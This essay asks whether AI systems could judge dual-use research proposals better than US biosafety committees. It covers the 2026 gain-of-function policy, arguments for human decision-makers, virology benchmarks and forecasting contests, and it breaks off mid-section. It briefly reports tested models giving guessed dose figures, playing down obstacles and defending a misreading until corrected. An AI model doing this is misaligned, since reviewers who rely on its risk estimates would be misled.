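# Could AI systems judge dual-use research proposals better than current biosafety review?

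## How risky biological research is reviewed today

Dual-use research is done for a legitimate purpose but has results that someone could also use to cause harm. Much of biology loosely fits that definition, and most of it worries nobody. A small part involves microbes that could start an epidemic if they escaped, or findings that would help someone start one deliberately. In the United States and many other countries, committees decide whether such work may go ahead. Large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can now read a research proposal and rate its risk, which raises the question of whether they would make these decisions better than the committees do.

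Biosafety is the prevention of accidents. A technician who grows tuberculosis bacteria wears a respirator and works at a cabinet that draws air away from her face, so that she does not catch the disease or spread it. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft and misuse, so the same laboratory locks its freezer and records who takes out each vial. Dual-use research is harder to secure, because the hazard may lie in what the scientists learn. Research on how a bacterium survives an antibiotic helps doctors choose a better drug, but it could also help someone cause an infection that doctors could not treat.

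### Fifty years of American rules

American review of risky biological research began after biologists learned to move genes between organisms in the early 1970s, when nobody knew how dangerous the products might be. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for this recombinant DNA work in 1976. The guidelines left much of the checking to local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), at the institutions doing the work. An IBC must have at least five members, including two with no affiliation with the institution, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). Its members assess whether the laboratory's precautions match the hazard. They were not responsible in 1976 for judging whether someone else could misuse the published results, and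 they mostly still aren't.

Misuse of research became a policy concern after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that should get extra review before anyone carried them out or published them, and it proposed a national board to advise on such work. The government set up that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the same year. NSABB gives advice and has never had the power to stop a grant.

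The first government-wide policy on dual-use research came in 2012, during a public row over two bird-flu experiments. It required federal agencies to search their own grants for dual-use research of concern (DURC), defined as work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins that could have any of seven listed effects. A second policy, issued in September 2014, extended this duty to universities and other research institutions, and NIH (2014) told its grantees they had a year to comply. Each institution had to appoint an institutional review entity (IRE), a group of at least five people who assess the risk of misuse.

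In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, began a separate review of the most worrying proposals, those it expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are microbes that could spread widely among people and that the research would make more transmissible or more virulent. The review, called P3CO (for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), replaced a three-year pause in funding for some of those experiments. Outsiders could see little of how it worked. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, was still urging HHS in *High Risk Research* to tell the public more about how it assesses and mitigates risk.

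In May 2024 the White House merged the two tracks into one policy and gave institutions a year to prepare. NIH published its own version of the rules in January 2025, and West and Bohn explained them to university administrators that spring in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (2025). On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger property. Two days later NIH rescinded its instructions and stopped taking applications for such work (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). In June it began to terminate or suspend existing projects and gave all grant holders until the end of the month to check their own work for more such research (NIH, 2025). According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*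 (2026), a Chinese report on the American rules, 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The executive order called for a replacement policy within 120 days. It took more than fourteen months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Work falls into that category if it meets two tests. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a collapse in farm trade. The seven outcomes are:

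- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to drugs or harder to detect
- making it more stable or more easily spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent

These are very nearly the seven effects of the 2012 policy. The bigger changes are that the list of 15 agents is gone, so any microbe or toxin can count, and that the government now refuses to fund work it used to review and sometimes approve. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the first change as a move from a limited list to an approach centred on the consequences of research. Agencies may still fund a second category, potential DGOF research, which "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes, but only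 after a new national panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), has reviewed it.

The ban is tied to federal funding. Private companies that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list. The policy mentions artificial intelligence only as something for an interagency group to monitor in the life sciences, and gives it no role in the review.

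### One proposal under the 2026 rules

Suppose a veterinary microbiologist at a state university wants a federal grant to study why a bacterium that infects cattle has begun to turn up in farm workers. Most of her plan is to compare samples from cows with samples from people. In the last part, she would alter a laboratory strain to see which differences matter.

Before she applies, she must decide whether the work is DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and confirm her decision in writing. The last part of her plan could change which hosts the bacterium infects, so she marks the proposal as potential DGOF. If she had signed a negative attestation, a statement that the proposal falls into neither category, her university and the funding agency would still have had to check it, but the ITPRB would probably never have examined it. The ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25% of negative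 attestations each year, but it isn't required to audit any.

Her university's IRE reviews the proposal next. It must have at least five members, with enough expertise in the life sciences to review this kind of work and no conflicts of interest. The government encourages universities to add people from the local community and from the IBC but does not require it. The rules require the IRE and the microbiologist to write an initial analysis of risks and benefits together before the application goes in. She knows the experiment best, but she also wants the grant, which gives her a reason to understate the risks.

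A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the university attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher has classified it correctly. If the signature is false or careless, the U.S. government may, under the policy, revoke current funding and bar the researcher and the institution from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

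The funding agency does its own check of every life-science proposal it might fund, looking for hazards that the researcher and the university did not report. If the microbiologist's proposal is good enough to be a candidate for funding, the agency asks her and the IRE for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must show how she will change the experiment and what safeguards she will add to keep it from becoming DGOF research.

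Both documents go to the ITPRB, whose members are to come from fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. They are to send the agency a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an emergency or where national security requires it. The agency then makes the decision. The ITPRB must publish an annual report on its recommendations, without sensitive details.

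If the agency awards the grant, the IRE checks at least once a year that the microbiologist is following her plan. If her results ever suggest that the work may meet the definition of DGOF research, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Throughout this process, the IBC separately reviews the same laboratory for biosafety.

At several points in this chain, someone has to judge whether an outcome is likely enough to count. Under the policy, a project "has the potential" for an outcome if, generally, people with relevant scientific expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes experiments where experts would think the outcome "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy gives no number for either phrase, so one reader could honestly take "non-trivial" to mean one chance in a hundred and another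 could take it to mean one in ten.

Critics objected to this vagueness. Huxiu quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control of dangerous pathogen research, warning that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. Allen Segal of ASM, the American microbiologists' society, made a different complaint in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He would rather the country paid for safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that detects, prevents and treats illness.

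### What is in place so far

The microbiologist could not yet take her proposal through these steps. Counted from 20 July, the agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the ITPRB and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The November date assumes the 120 days that one passage of the policy allows for guidance, which is the figure NIH uses, but another passage allows 180. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to establish their IREs. Searches of news and official notices in early December 2026 found no announcement of the ITPRB or the guidance. On the public record both are late, though an agency may have acted without publicity or the searches may have missed a notice.

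NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, continues the earlier suspensions of potential DGOF projects until the guidance and the review body exist. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed these projects as paused. AI reviewers can be compared with the older review bodies, which have a record that people can examine, but not yet with the ITPRB, which would handle the hardest American cases and has no public decisions.

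On 19 August 2026 NIH also published a draft policy to replace the biosafety guidelines that date back to 1976, with comments open until 19 October. The current guidelines cover engineered genetic material. The draft, set out in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would also cover ordinary disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions, and would apply to privately funded laboratory work at any institution that receives NIH money. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

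Under the draft policy, IBCs would have less routine work but would have to be more open, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). At present the whole committee must review every project that needs its approval. The draft would let one or a few members approve certain low-risk classes on the committee's behalf, such as work with well-characterised cell lines. Only committee members could do this, so an AI system could not fill the role. IBCs could also let laboratories relax their containment for moderately hazardous microbes without asking NIH, but NIH would still make the first decision on the more dangerous groups. Institutions would give a written assurance, valid for four years, that they comply with the policy. The committees would keep their two unaffiliated members, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

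Institutions have had to post the minutes of IBC meetings online since June 2025. The draft would also require them to post reports of incidents and accidents, including minor ones that never reach NIH, and to use the same templates for minutes and reports. These changes may matter more than the rest of the draft for comparing reviewers, human or AI, because there has never been a large public set of comparable biosafety decisions to test them on.

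Other countries divide the work of review differently. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 requires laboratories to have a federal licence to work with most disease-causing agents, whoever pays for the research. In Britain, laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive of work with genetically modified microbes and wait for its consent in the more dangerous classes. Reviewing the potential for misuse is mainly left to research funders, who ask applicants about it. Germany relies more on scientists to regulate themselves. Its main research funder and its national academy of sciences formed a joint committee on security-relevant research in 2014, and universities have local ethics committees that give advisory opinions. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk and requires approval or registration for the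 first two.

### Four tasks, and what "better" could mean

Judging a proposal involves four tasks, and an AI system could be good at one and useless at another. The microbiologist's application shows how the tasks differ.

First, somebody has to notice that the last part of her plan could change which hosts the bacterium infects. Spotting this hazard mostly takes careful reading and wide knowledge, because applicants don't always describe the risky step as risky and sometimes don't realise that it is. Next, somebody has to rate the risk by asking how likely the change is, how likely an escape or a theft is, and how many people would fall ill. These questions have factual answers, though nobody may ever learn them. Weighing the risk against the benefit requires a value judgement. A reviewer who knew every probability would still have to decide how much danger to the public a better understanding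 of a cattle disease is worth, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that. Last, somebody has to set conditions, such as requiring her to work with a weakened strain or show her results to the IRE before she publishes. That takes knowledge of her laboratory and staff, much of which is in no document, and the authority to make her comply.

The 2026 rules divide these tasks among several parties. The researcher does most of the spotting, with the university and the agency as a check. The researcher and the IRE do the first rating and weighing. The ITPRB's formal job is only to classify a project, making sure that it does not meet the definition of DGOF research. But a footnote to that definition says that a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments should be weighed against its possible harms, so classifying a project also requires judging its value.

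Better review would mean fewer missed hazards, where a dangerous proposal passes, and fewer false alarms, where a reviewer stops or flags a harmless one. A reviewer can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, for example by flagging every proposal so that no hazard is missed. A claim that an AI system "catches more" therefore means little without its false alarm rate, especially when real hazards are rare. If 5 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and a reviewer catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 50 of the 54 flags are mistaken. These numbers are invented, as nobody knows the true rate. Each false alarm may delay a laboratory's work by months, and the tuberculosis projects suspended since 2025 may be examples. A missed hazard could do far more harm, so a sensible reviewer would tolerate many false alarms, but not an unlimited number.

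Counting errors also requires knowing the right answer, which is seldom possible here. Most dangerous experiments will end without an accident, so a safe outcome does not show that the approval was sound. The American rules also make expert opinion the standard, because they treat a project as potentially harmful when experts would generally expect a harmful outcome. An AI reviewer cannot beat experts as a whole at saying what they would expect, though it could beat the five who sit on one university's IRE. Showing that it sees real dangers that experts generally overlook would require a different standard, such as experiments whose results are already known.

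A reviewer could also be better by being less noisy. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. For example, the microbiologist's proposal might pass at one university and fail at another, or pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon. Less noise is fairer to applicants and makes it harder to shop around for a lenient committee. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reviewer can make the same mistake every time.

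Reviewers can also be captured, meaning that they put the interests of the people under review, or of whoever appointed them, above those of the public. The university chooses the experts who serve on an IRE, and it wants the grant, which can influence even honest members. An AI system has no colleagues at the university, but it could be captured by whoever builds it, buys it or writes its instructions.

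The last sense of "better" concerns the people affected by a decision: the applicant and the laboratory's neighbours. They may want reasons they can check and a way to object, even when the reviewer has an excellent record. The present system often doesn't provide these. When NIH suspended projects in June 2025, for example, it announced that it would consider no requests for exceptions.

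## The case for leaving the decision to human committees

Someone could accept that AI systems will soon read proposals more carefully than most committee members do, and still hold that people must decide. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for this in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*. They conclude that "humans must always be the final decider" for IBCs, for the institutional review boards (IRBs) that protect research participants, and for the committees that oversee animal experiments.

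The seven authors have first-hand experience of these committees. Their employers include Northwestern University, the association that accredits American programmes for protecting research participants, and Advarra, a company that sells committee review to research institutions. An AI reviewer that replaced committees would threaten Advarra's business, while one that made committees cheaper to run might help it, so it isn't obvious whether the company would gain or lose from AI review. The authors acknowledge that committees are expensive. One leading academic centre told them that its IRB cost about $4.5 million to run in 2024, and they suspect that biosafety and animal committees need similarly large sums.

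Some of their objections concern faults in current AI tools that better tools might not have. Those objections aren't enough to show that human committees should always make the decision, but three of their other arguments might be.

### Local knowledge

Hosseini and colleagues don't set out the argument from local knowledge in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. How dangerous an experiment is depends partly on who does it, in which rooms and with what equipment.
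2. The written proposal leaves much of that out.
3. An AI reviewer knows only what is in the written proposal.
4. So an AI reviewer can't properly judge how dangerous the experiment is.

The first premise is hard to dispute. According to the current NIH biosafety guidelines, the safety of an experiment "depends on the individual conducting such activities", and no set of rules can anticipate every situation. An IBC therefore has to consider the staff's training and supervision, the protective equipment and the plan for spills. Two universities could submit the cattle microbiologist's proposal word for word, even if one would give the work to a technician with twenty years' experience and the other to a new student every summer. The second premise is largely true of ordinary paperwork. A form may record that everyone has had safety training without showing whether they paid attention.

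The third premise is weaker, because many human reviewers also depend on paperwork. The ITPRB will work mainly from what the microbiologist and her IRE have written. Under U.S. government policy, it can request more information, but the same people will supply it. If a lack of first-hand knowledge disqualifies an AI system, it would seem to disqualify the ITPRB too.

Even an IBC can be a long way from the laboratory. NIH's *Externally Administered Institutional Biosafety Committees (IBCs)* (2011) allows an institution to use a committee run by another university or by a company. The committee must document that it knows about the investigators' training, the laboratory conditions and the operating procedures. It must also show that somebody at the institution has the authority to carry out its instructions. One person, such as the biosafety officer, can meet both requirements. NIH has thus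 accepted for years that an officer can pass local knowledge to a distant committee, and she could probably pass much of it to an AI system too.

A defender of committees can reply that, besides reporting facts, the biosafety officer notices things nobody thought to ask about and can stop the work. Committee members who doubt her account can inspect the site themselves. This is a good reason to keep a person with authority on the site, but it doesn't show that a person must make the decision, since the officer could report to an AI reviewer and carry out its instructions.

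The argument is also much stronger for accidents than for misuse. A careless laboratory is more likely to let a microbe escape, but a published finding that would help someone cause an untreatable infection is just as useful to them if the laboratory was careful. Local knowledge still matters for preventing theft and judging whether staff can be trusted, but it matters less for dual-use research whose main hazard is the result.

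Hosseini and colleagues state that AI tools cannot currently make comprehensive assessments of staff expertise, facilities and equipment, but they cite no test of an AI system reviewing biosafety proposals. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 study in which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ten IRB scenarios to three chatbots that are now several generations old. The chatbots spotted conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent. Hosseini and colleagues also cite early studies in which AI models troubleshot laboratory procedures better than experienced microbiologists, so the tools' limits may not come from a lack of technical knowledge.

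### Value judgment

Even if an AI reviewer had all the local facts, weighing the risk against the benefit would still take a value judgement, and the people in danger may not be the ones who benefit. Hosseini and colleagues add the moral premise that people should make such choices because they can understand what is at stake and answer for what they decide. If that is right, an AI system may inform the decision but must not make it, however good its predictions become.

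One objection is that people could choose the values in advance and leave an AI system to apply them. A legislature that sets a speed limit accepts some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys, and nobody thinks the camera that enforces the limit has made a moral judgement. Similarly, a government could decide how likely a pathogen must be to change host before that risk counts, and how much added risk the prospect of a vaccine would justify. This might be more democratic than the present system, in which each university's experts apply their own thresholds, which they may never state.

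But nobody has written such thresholds down. The American policy puts no number on "non-trivial likelihood", and NIH concedes that its guidelines "will never be complete or final", because nobody can foresee all the experiments. Whoever decides a case that the rules don't cover has to make a value judgement. Even in emergencies, the U.S. government's 2026 policy leaves a lot to judgement. The head of an agency, after consulting the White House science office and the national security adviser, may request a faster review "if the potential benefits of the research exceed the potential risks", but the passage gives no scale for comparing the two. An AI system could produce an answer, but it would be based on values that no public body had chosen.

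That reply is persuasive for new kinds of experiment, which are the most likely to reach a national panel. It is much less persuasive for repeated requests to work with a familiar laboratory strain, because earlier decisions show what the committee will accept.

Hosseini and colleagues also draw on a review by Milford and colleagues, which found that animal committees have no standard method for weighing harm against benefit and that their approaches vary widely with their members and those members' experience. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that these judgements require human values and negotiation. A sceptic could infer from the same finding that the outcome depends on which committee an applicant happens to get. Disagreement among experts is one of the main reasons people give for trying AI reviewers.

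A related worry is that people will stop thinking about the ethics of their work if software does it for them. One AI tool might draft the microbiologist's section on risk and another might summarise it for the committee, without anyone thinking hard about the experiment. Hosseini and colleagues admit that many institutions already use checklists, sometimes bought from outside, whose reasoning users may not understand. They believe AI would make this worse, which is plausible, but they give no measurement of the effect.

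They don't claim that human committees are reliable. One of their examples is the death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators attributed her death partly to a poor search of the literature on the drug's risks, and both the investigator and the IRB were partly blamed. An AI system might well have helped with that search. The authors answer that human failures cannot justify tools that bring "more or different" errors. More errors would be a strong reason to reject a tool, but different errors might be a reason to use it, because a reviewer with different weaknesses can catch what the committee missed.

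### Representation

If a microbe escaped from the microbiologist's laboratory, the first people to fall ill might be her staff, their families and the neighbours. The neighbours never agreed to take that risk. According to the argument from representation, people exposed to a danger they didn't choose should have a say in it, which means one of them must take part in the decision. An AI system can't fill that role because it isn't one of the people exposed.

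NIH's rules for IBCs lend this idea some support. The two unaffiliated members must "represent the interest of the surrounding community", as quoted on the University of Kansas Medical Center's *committee membership* page. An externally run committee can draw its experts from anywhere in the country, but even if it is based far away, its unaffiliated members must be local to the research site. Under NIH's conditions, a company that runs one committee for a clinical trial at twenty hospitals needs two such members for each hospital.

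Local residents have little representation in practice, because two members can lose every vote on a committee of five. They have even less when the stakes are higher, because an IRE need not include local people and the ITPRB is to draw its members from professional fields. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, who asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". Two residents of an American university town also have no mandate to speak for the people on every continent whom a pandemic could kill.

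Defenders of committees can answer that this is a reason to give the public more seats, or better ones. A resident on a committee can reject reassurances, insist on a plain answer about what happens when the ventilation fails, or resign in protest. An AI system instructed to consider the community's interests would do so on terms someone else had written.

Still, the argument supports keeping the community's seats and doesn't settle whether people or AI systems should fill the others. If the neighbours were properly consulted and preferred an AI reviewer to the university's experts, their right to a say would count in favour of using one, which Hosseini and colleagues rule out.

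### What AI could do under this view

Hosseini and colleagues would let AI tools find similar applications that an IBC had reviewed before, so that the committee treats like cases alike. A tool could also compare a proposed genetic change with those in the published literature and bring real data into the risk assessment. Once a person had decided that an application to one of the three kinds of committee needed only a quick review, a tool could check that it included all the required parts.

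They would also let a committee run an AI tool after finishing its own review, to check whether the decision fits earlier ones and whether the members overlooked an issue. They want the committee's review to come first because using the tool beforehand, even just to sort applications, may sway the members or tempt them to read a summary instead of the proposal. The tool should be validated and hosted on the institution's own computers. They acknowledge that this takes staff, computing power and maintenance, which could cancel the savings.

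They want federal rules to specify that an AI system can neither vote nor count towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. The reason they give is that counting it would imply it was a sentient person. This is weak, since a rule could give a system a vote without implying that it is sentient. Their point about accountability is stronger, because a member who votes can be made to defend the vote, although legal responsibility raises its own difficulties.

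Supporters of human committees also don't think it is enough to have a person somewhere in the process. They point to scientific papers with obvious AI-generated errors that authors, editors and peer reviewers all missed. A committee that signs whatever the software recommends would defeat the purpose of a rule that humans make the final decision, even though it would technically comply.

### NIH's ban on AI in peer review

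Hosseini and colleagues found no official guidance on the responsible use of AI in these committees at the time of writing. NIH does have a rule for a related activity, peer review of grant applications, in which outside scientists judge the quality of the proposed research. Its notice of 23 June 2023, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, bars those scientists from using large language models or other generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Both they and members of NIH's advisory councils must sign an agreement not to do so. NIH may make exceptions for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility.

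NIH's reason is confidentiality. To get a useful critique from an AI tool, a reviewer has to give it a detailed account of someone's unpublished ideas, and NIH says there is "no guarantee of where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used" afterwards. NIH's blog post *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* makes the same case.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Should the NIH allow AI for peer review?* (2023) challenged this reasoning, noting that a reviewer can run a model locally and so avoid sharing anything. It also called NIH's wording unclear, because the notice prohibits generative AI in general but elsewhere refers to "online generative AI tools". On local hosting, Hosseini and colleagues warn that even a university's own system could store sensitive details or leak them through its logs. Their concern is room numbers and staff names in animal research, which activists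 might exploit, but a plan to make a microbe more dangerous would need at least as much protection.

The ban still stands, as far as the public record shows. NIH (2026) repeated it in a May reminder to researchers, its policy page *Artificial Intelligence* still gives the 2023 notice as the agency's position, and searches found no later notice lifting it. The reminder also covers applicants. NIH won't consider applications that AI has substantially developed, and it accepts no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher, partly because AI tools have increased the number submitted.

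The 2023 notice covers NIH's own peer reviewers and advisers. It doesn't mention IBCs or IREs, so a university biosafety committee that used an AI tool would not break this rule, though it might break a confidentiality agreement. The ban also gives little support to the view that humans must always decide, because NIH objects to where the information might go, and a secure enough system would resolve that objection.

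Other American funders set different limits on AI in review. The National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools unless the agency has approved them. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, is going further in one programme. According to its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, secure language models will organise and summarise the initial submissions, while human experts remain responsible for every evaluation and decision. This is close to what Hosseini and colleagues recommend, except that the AI tool reads the proposals first.

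## The case for letting AI systems decide

ARPA-H's experts will read an AI summary and then decide for themselves. Under the opposite arrangement, an AI reviewer's decision would stand unless someone appealed to a human panel. Nobody seems to have defended this in print for biosafety. A case for it has to draw on psychology research, tests of AI models' biological knowledge, forecasting contests and the practice of other institutions, none of which was meant to settle who should approve experiments.

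In the most defensible version, a public body would first put numbers on phrases like "non-trivial likelihood", so that the AI reviewer didn't have to invent the values it applied. The cattle microbiologist would submit her plan with the biosafety officer's account of the laboratory. The AI reviewer would approve it, refuse it or set conditions, and a panel of people would hear appeals. A defender would say that committee members are also guessing when they rate a risk, so whoever guesses better should decide. If the AI system guesses better, people who overrule it will, on average, make the decision worse.

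### Fixed rules against expert judgment

The oldest support for letting AI systems decide comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). It compared having an expert read a file and form an opinion with having a clerk put a few facts from the same file into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do at college. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

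*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 such studies from psychology and medicine. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts clearly won in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the idea that meeting an applicant improves a decision. In medical diagnosis, however, formulas have rarely beaten doctors outright, and the two often differ mainly in how many false alarms they accept for each illness caught.

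Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could beat experts, as long as each weight had the correct sign, positive or negative. Giving every factor the same weight worked better still. One likely reason is that people weigh the same fact differently from one file to the next, while a formula's weights stay fixed.

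In all these studies, researchers knew how each case turned out, such as whether a prisoner broke parole, so they could fit a formula to past cases and count its mistakes on new ones. Biosafety committees seldom learn whether an approval was sound. Dawes's result helps a little, because equal weights require knowing only which factors raise the risk. A 1970 finding by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg also helps. He reported that a formula fitted to a clinician's past judgments was usually slightly more accurate than the clinician, which suggests that a rule built from an IBC's old decisions could be more consistent than the IBC. But the rule would repeat any errors the whole committee shares, and probably nobody would find out, whereas Goldberg could check his formulas against the patients' actual diagnoses.

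A large language model also probably does not count as a formula in Meehl's sense. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, mostly without records of how experiments turned out, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. In those respects it is more like a very well-read expert. A system would be closer to what Meehl studied if the model extracted the facts, such as the microbe, the planned change and the containment, and a published formula combined them. The research on fixed rules supports that design much more strongly than asking a model for its overall opinion.

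Meehl pointed out that a pure formula can leave out an unusual fact that changes the prediction. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes most weeks, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. Proposals for new kinds of experiment are likely to contain such facts, and a language model might take them into account where a formula would not.

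### What the models know

A reviewer needs to know a lot of biology to judge what an experiment might produce. The best-known measure of this knowledge in AI models is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed mainly by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* (2025). Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, many of which include images, and tried to make them impossible to answer with a web search.

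Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed at best about one time in sixteen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. The experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025. It also beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their specialities.

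Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in November 2022 and April 2025. Gains since then have been slower. According to SecureBio, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported 58% for its Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for the slightly older Mythos 5. Differences of a few points mean little, since two of Anthropic's models swapped ranks when the company changed how it ran the test.

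Models from several developers now do this well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 models on the text-only questions. Beam tied for third at 52% with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases models for download. If a university can run a model this knowledgeable on its own computers, NIH's concern about where confidential proposals end up is easier to address.

Zhang and colleagues also gave biology questions to ten people with no background in the subject, including graduates in English and film. With help from AI models, these novices averaged 27.7% on the VCT, against 5.1% with only the internet, and beat the experts' average. But on most of the tests the models did better alone, which bears directly on who should make the final decision. On a test of molecular biology methods, assisted novices scored 25.3% and the models by themselves 49.2%. The novices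 were apparently discarding good answers or asking for the wrong things.

This is about the best evidence available that a human with the final say can make an AI system's answers worse. It isn't very good evidence about institutional biosafety committees, whose members have relevant expertise that participants such as film graduates lacked. The pattern reversed on one hard general exam, where people using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, although a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

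None of these questions is about whether an experiment should go ahead, and the VCT leaves out openly hazardous material. Testers who worked with the models at length were less impressed by their judgment than by their knowledge. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale of tenfold or more, gave dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. They mostly used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, which may have been worse in these ways. SecureBio's biologists thought GPT-5.6 Sol still needed human input because of its limited judgment and perspective. When they tested GPT-5.5, it misread a paper and kept defending its misreading until they pointed out the mistake.

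Those faults matter a good deal for a reviewer whose verdict stands unless appealed. A tenfold error can make a risk of one in a hundred look like one in ten, which could decide the cattle proposal either way. Anthropic also observed that the people who caught the model's errors were those who knew how to challenge it. Under the proposed arrangement, such people would see a case only on appeal.

### Forecasting contests

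Rating a risk means estimating a probability, and forecasting contests test that skill more directly than biology exams do. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points per question. They led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than 90% of the time.

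Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team made up of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so an agency that bought an average system would get much worse performance than the headline result.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in late August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second. On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compared models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.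 Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the models were compared with people who were no longer taking part. Good Judgment sells such people's forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats.

The contests are good evidence that AI systems can reason about uncertain events, but it is less clear how far this carries over to biosafety. Contest questions are about things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the answers are known within months. A biosafety reviewer may need to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and a hundred questions would almost never reveal that a forecaster had confused the two. Forecasting skill is most relevant to the reviewer's questions that are easier to check, such as whether a given alteration will let a bacterium grow in human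 cells.

### Coverage, speed and testing

Even at the 25% maximum, the ITPRB's random audits would miss about three in four wrongly signed negative attestations, though the university and the agency would have checked them. An AI reviewer could read every proposal, including its appendices. At the error rates assumed earlier, about 54 in 1,000 applicants would face a refusal or new conditions, and the appeal panel could give anyone who appealed a proper hearing.

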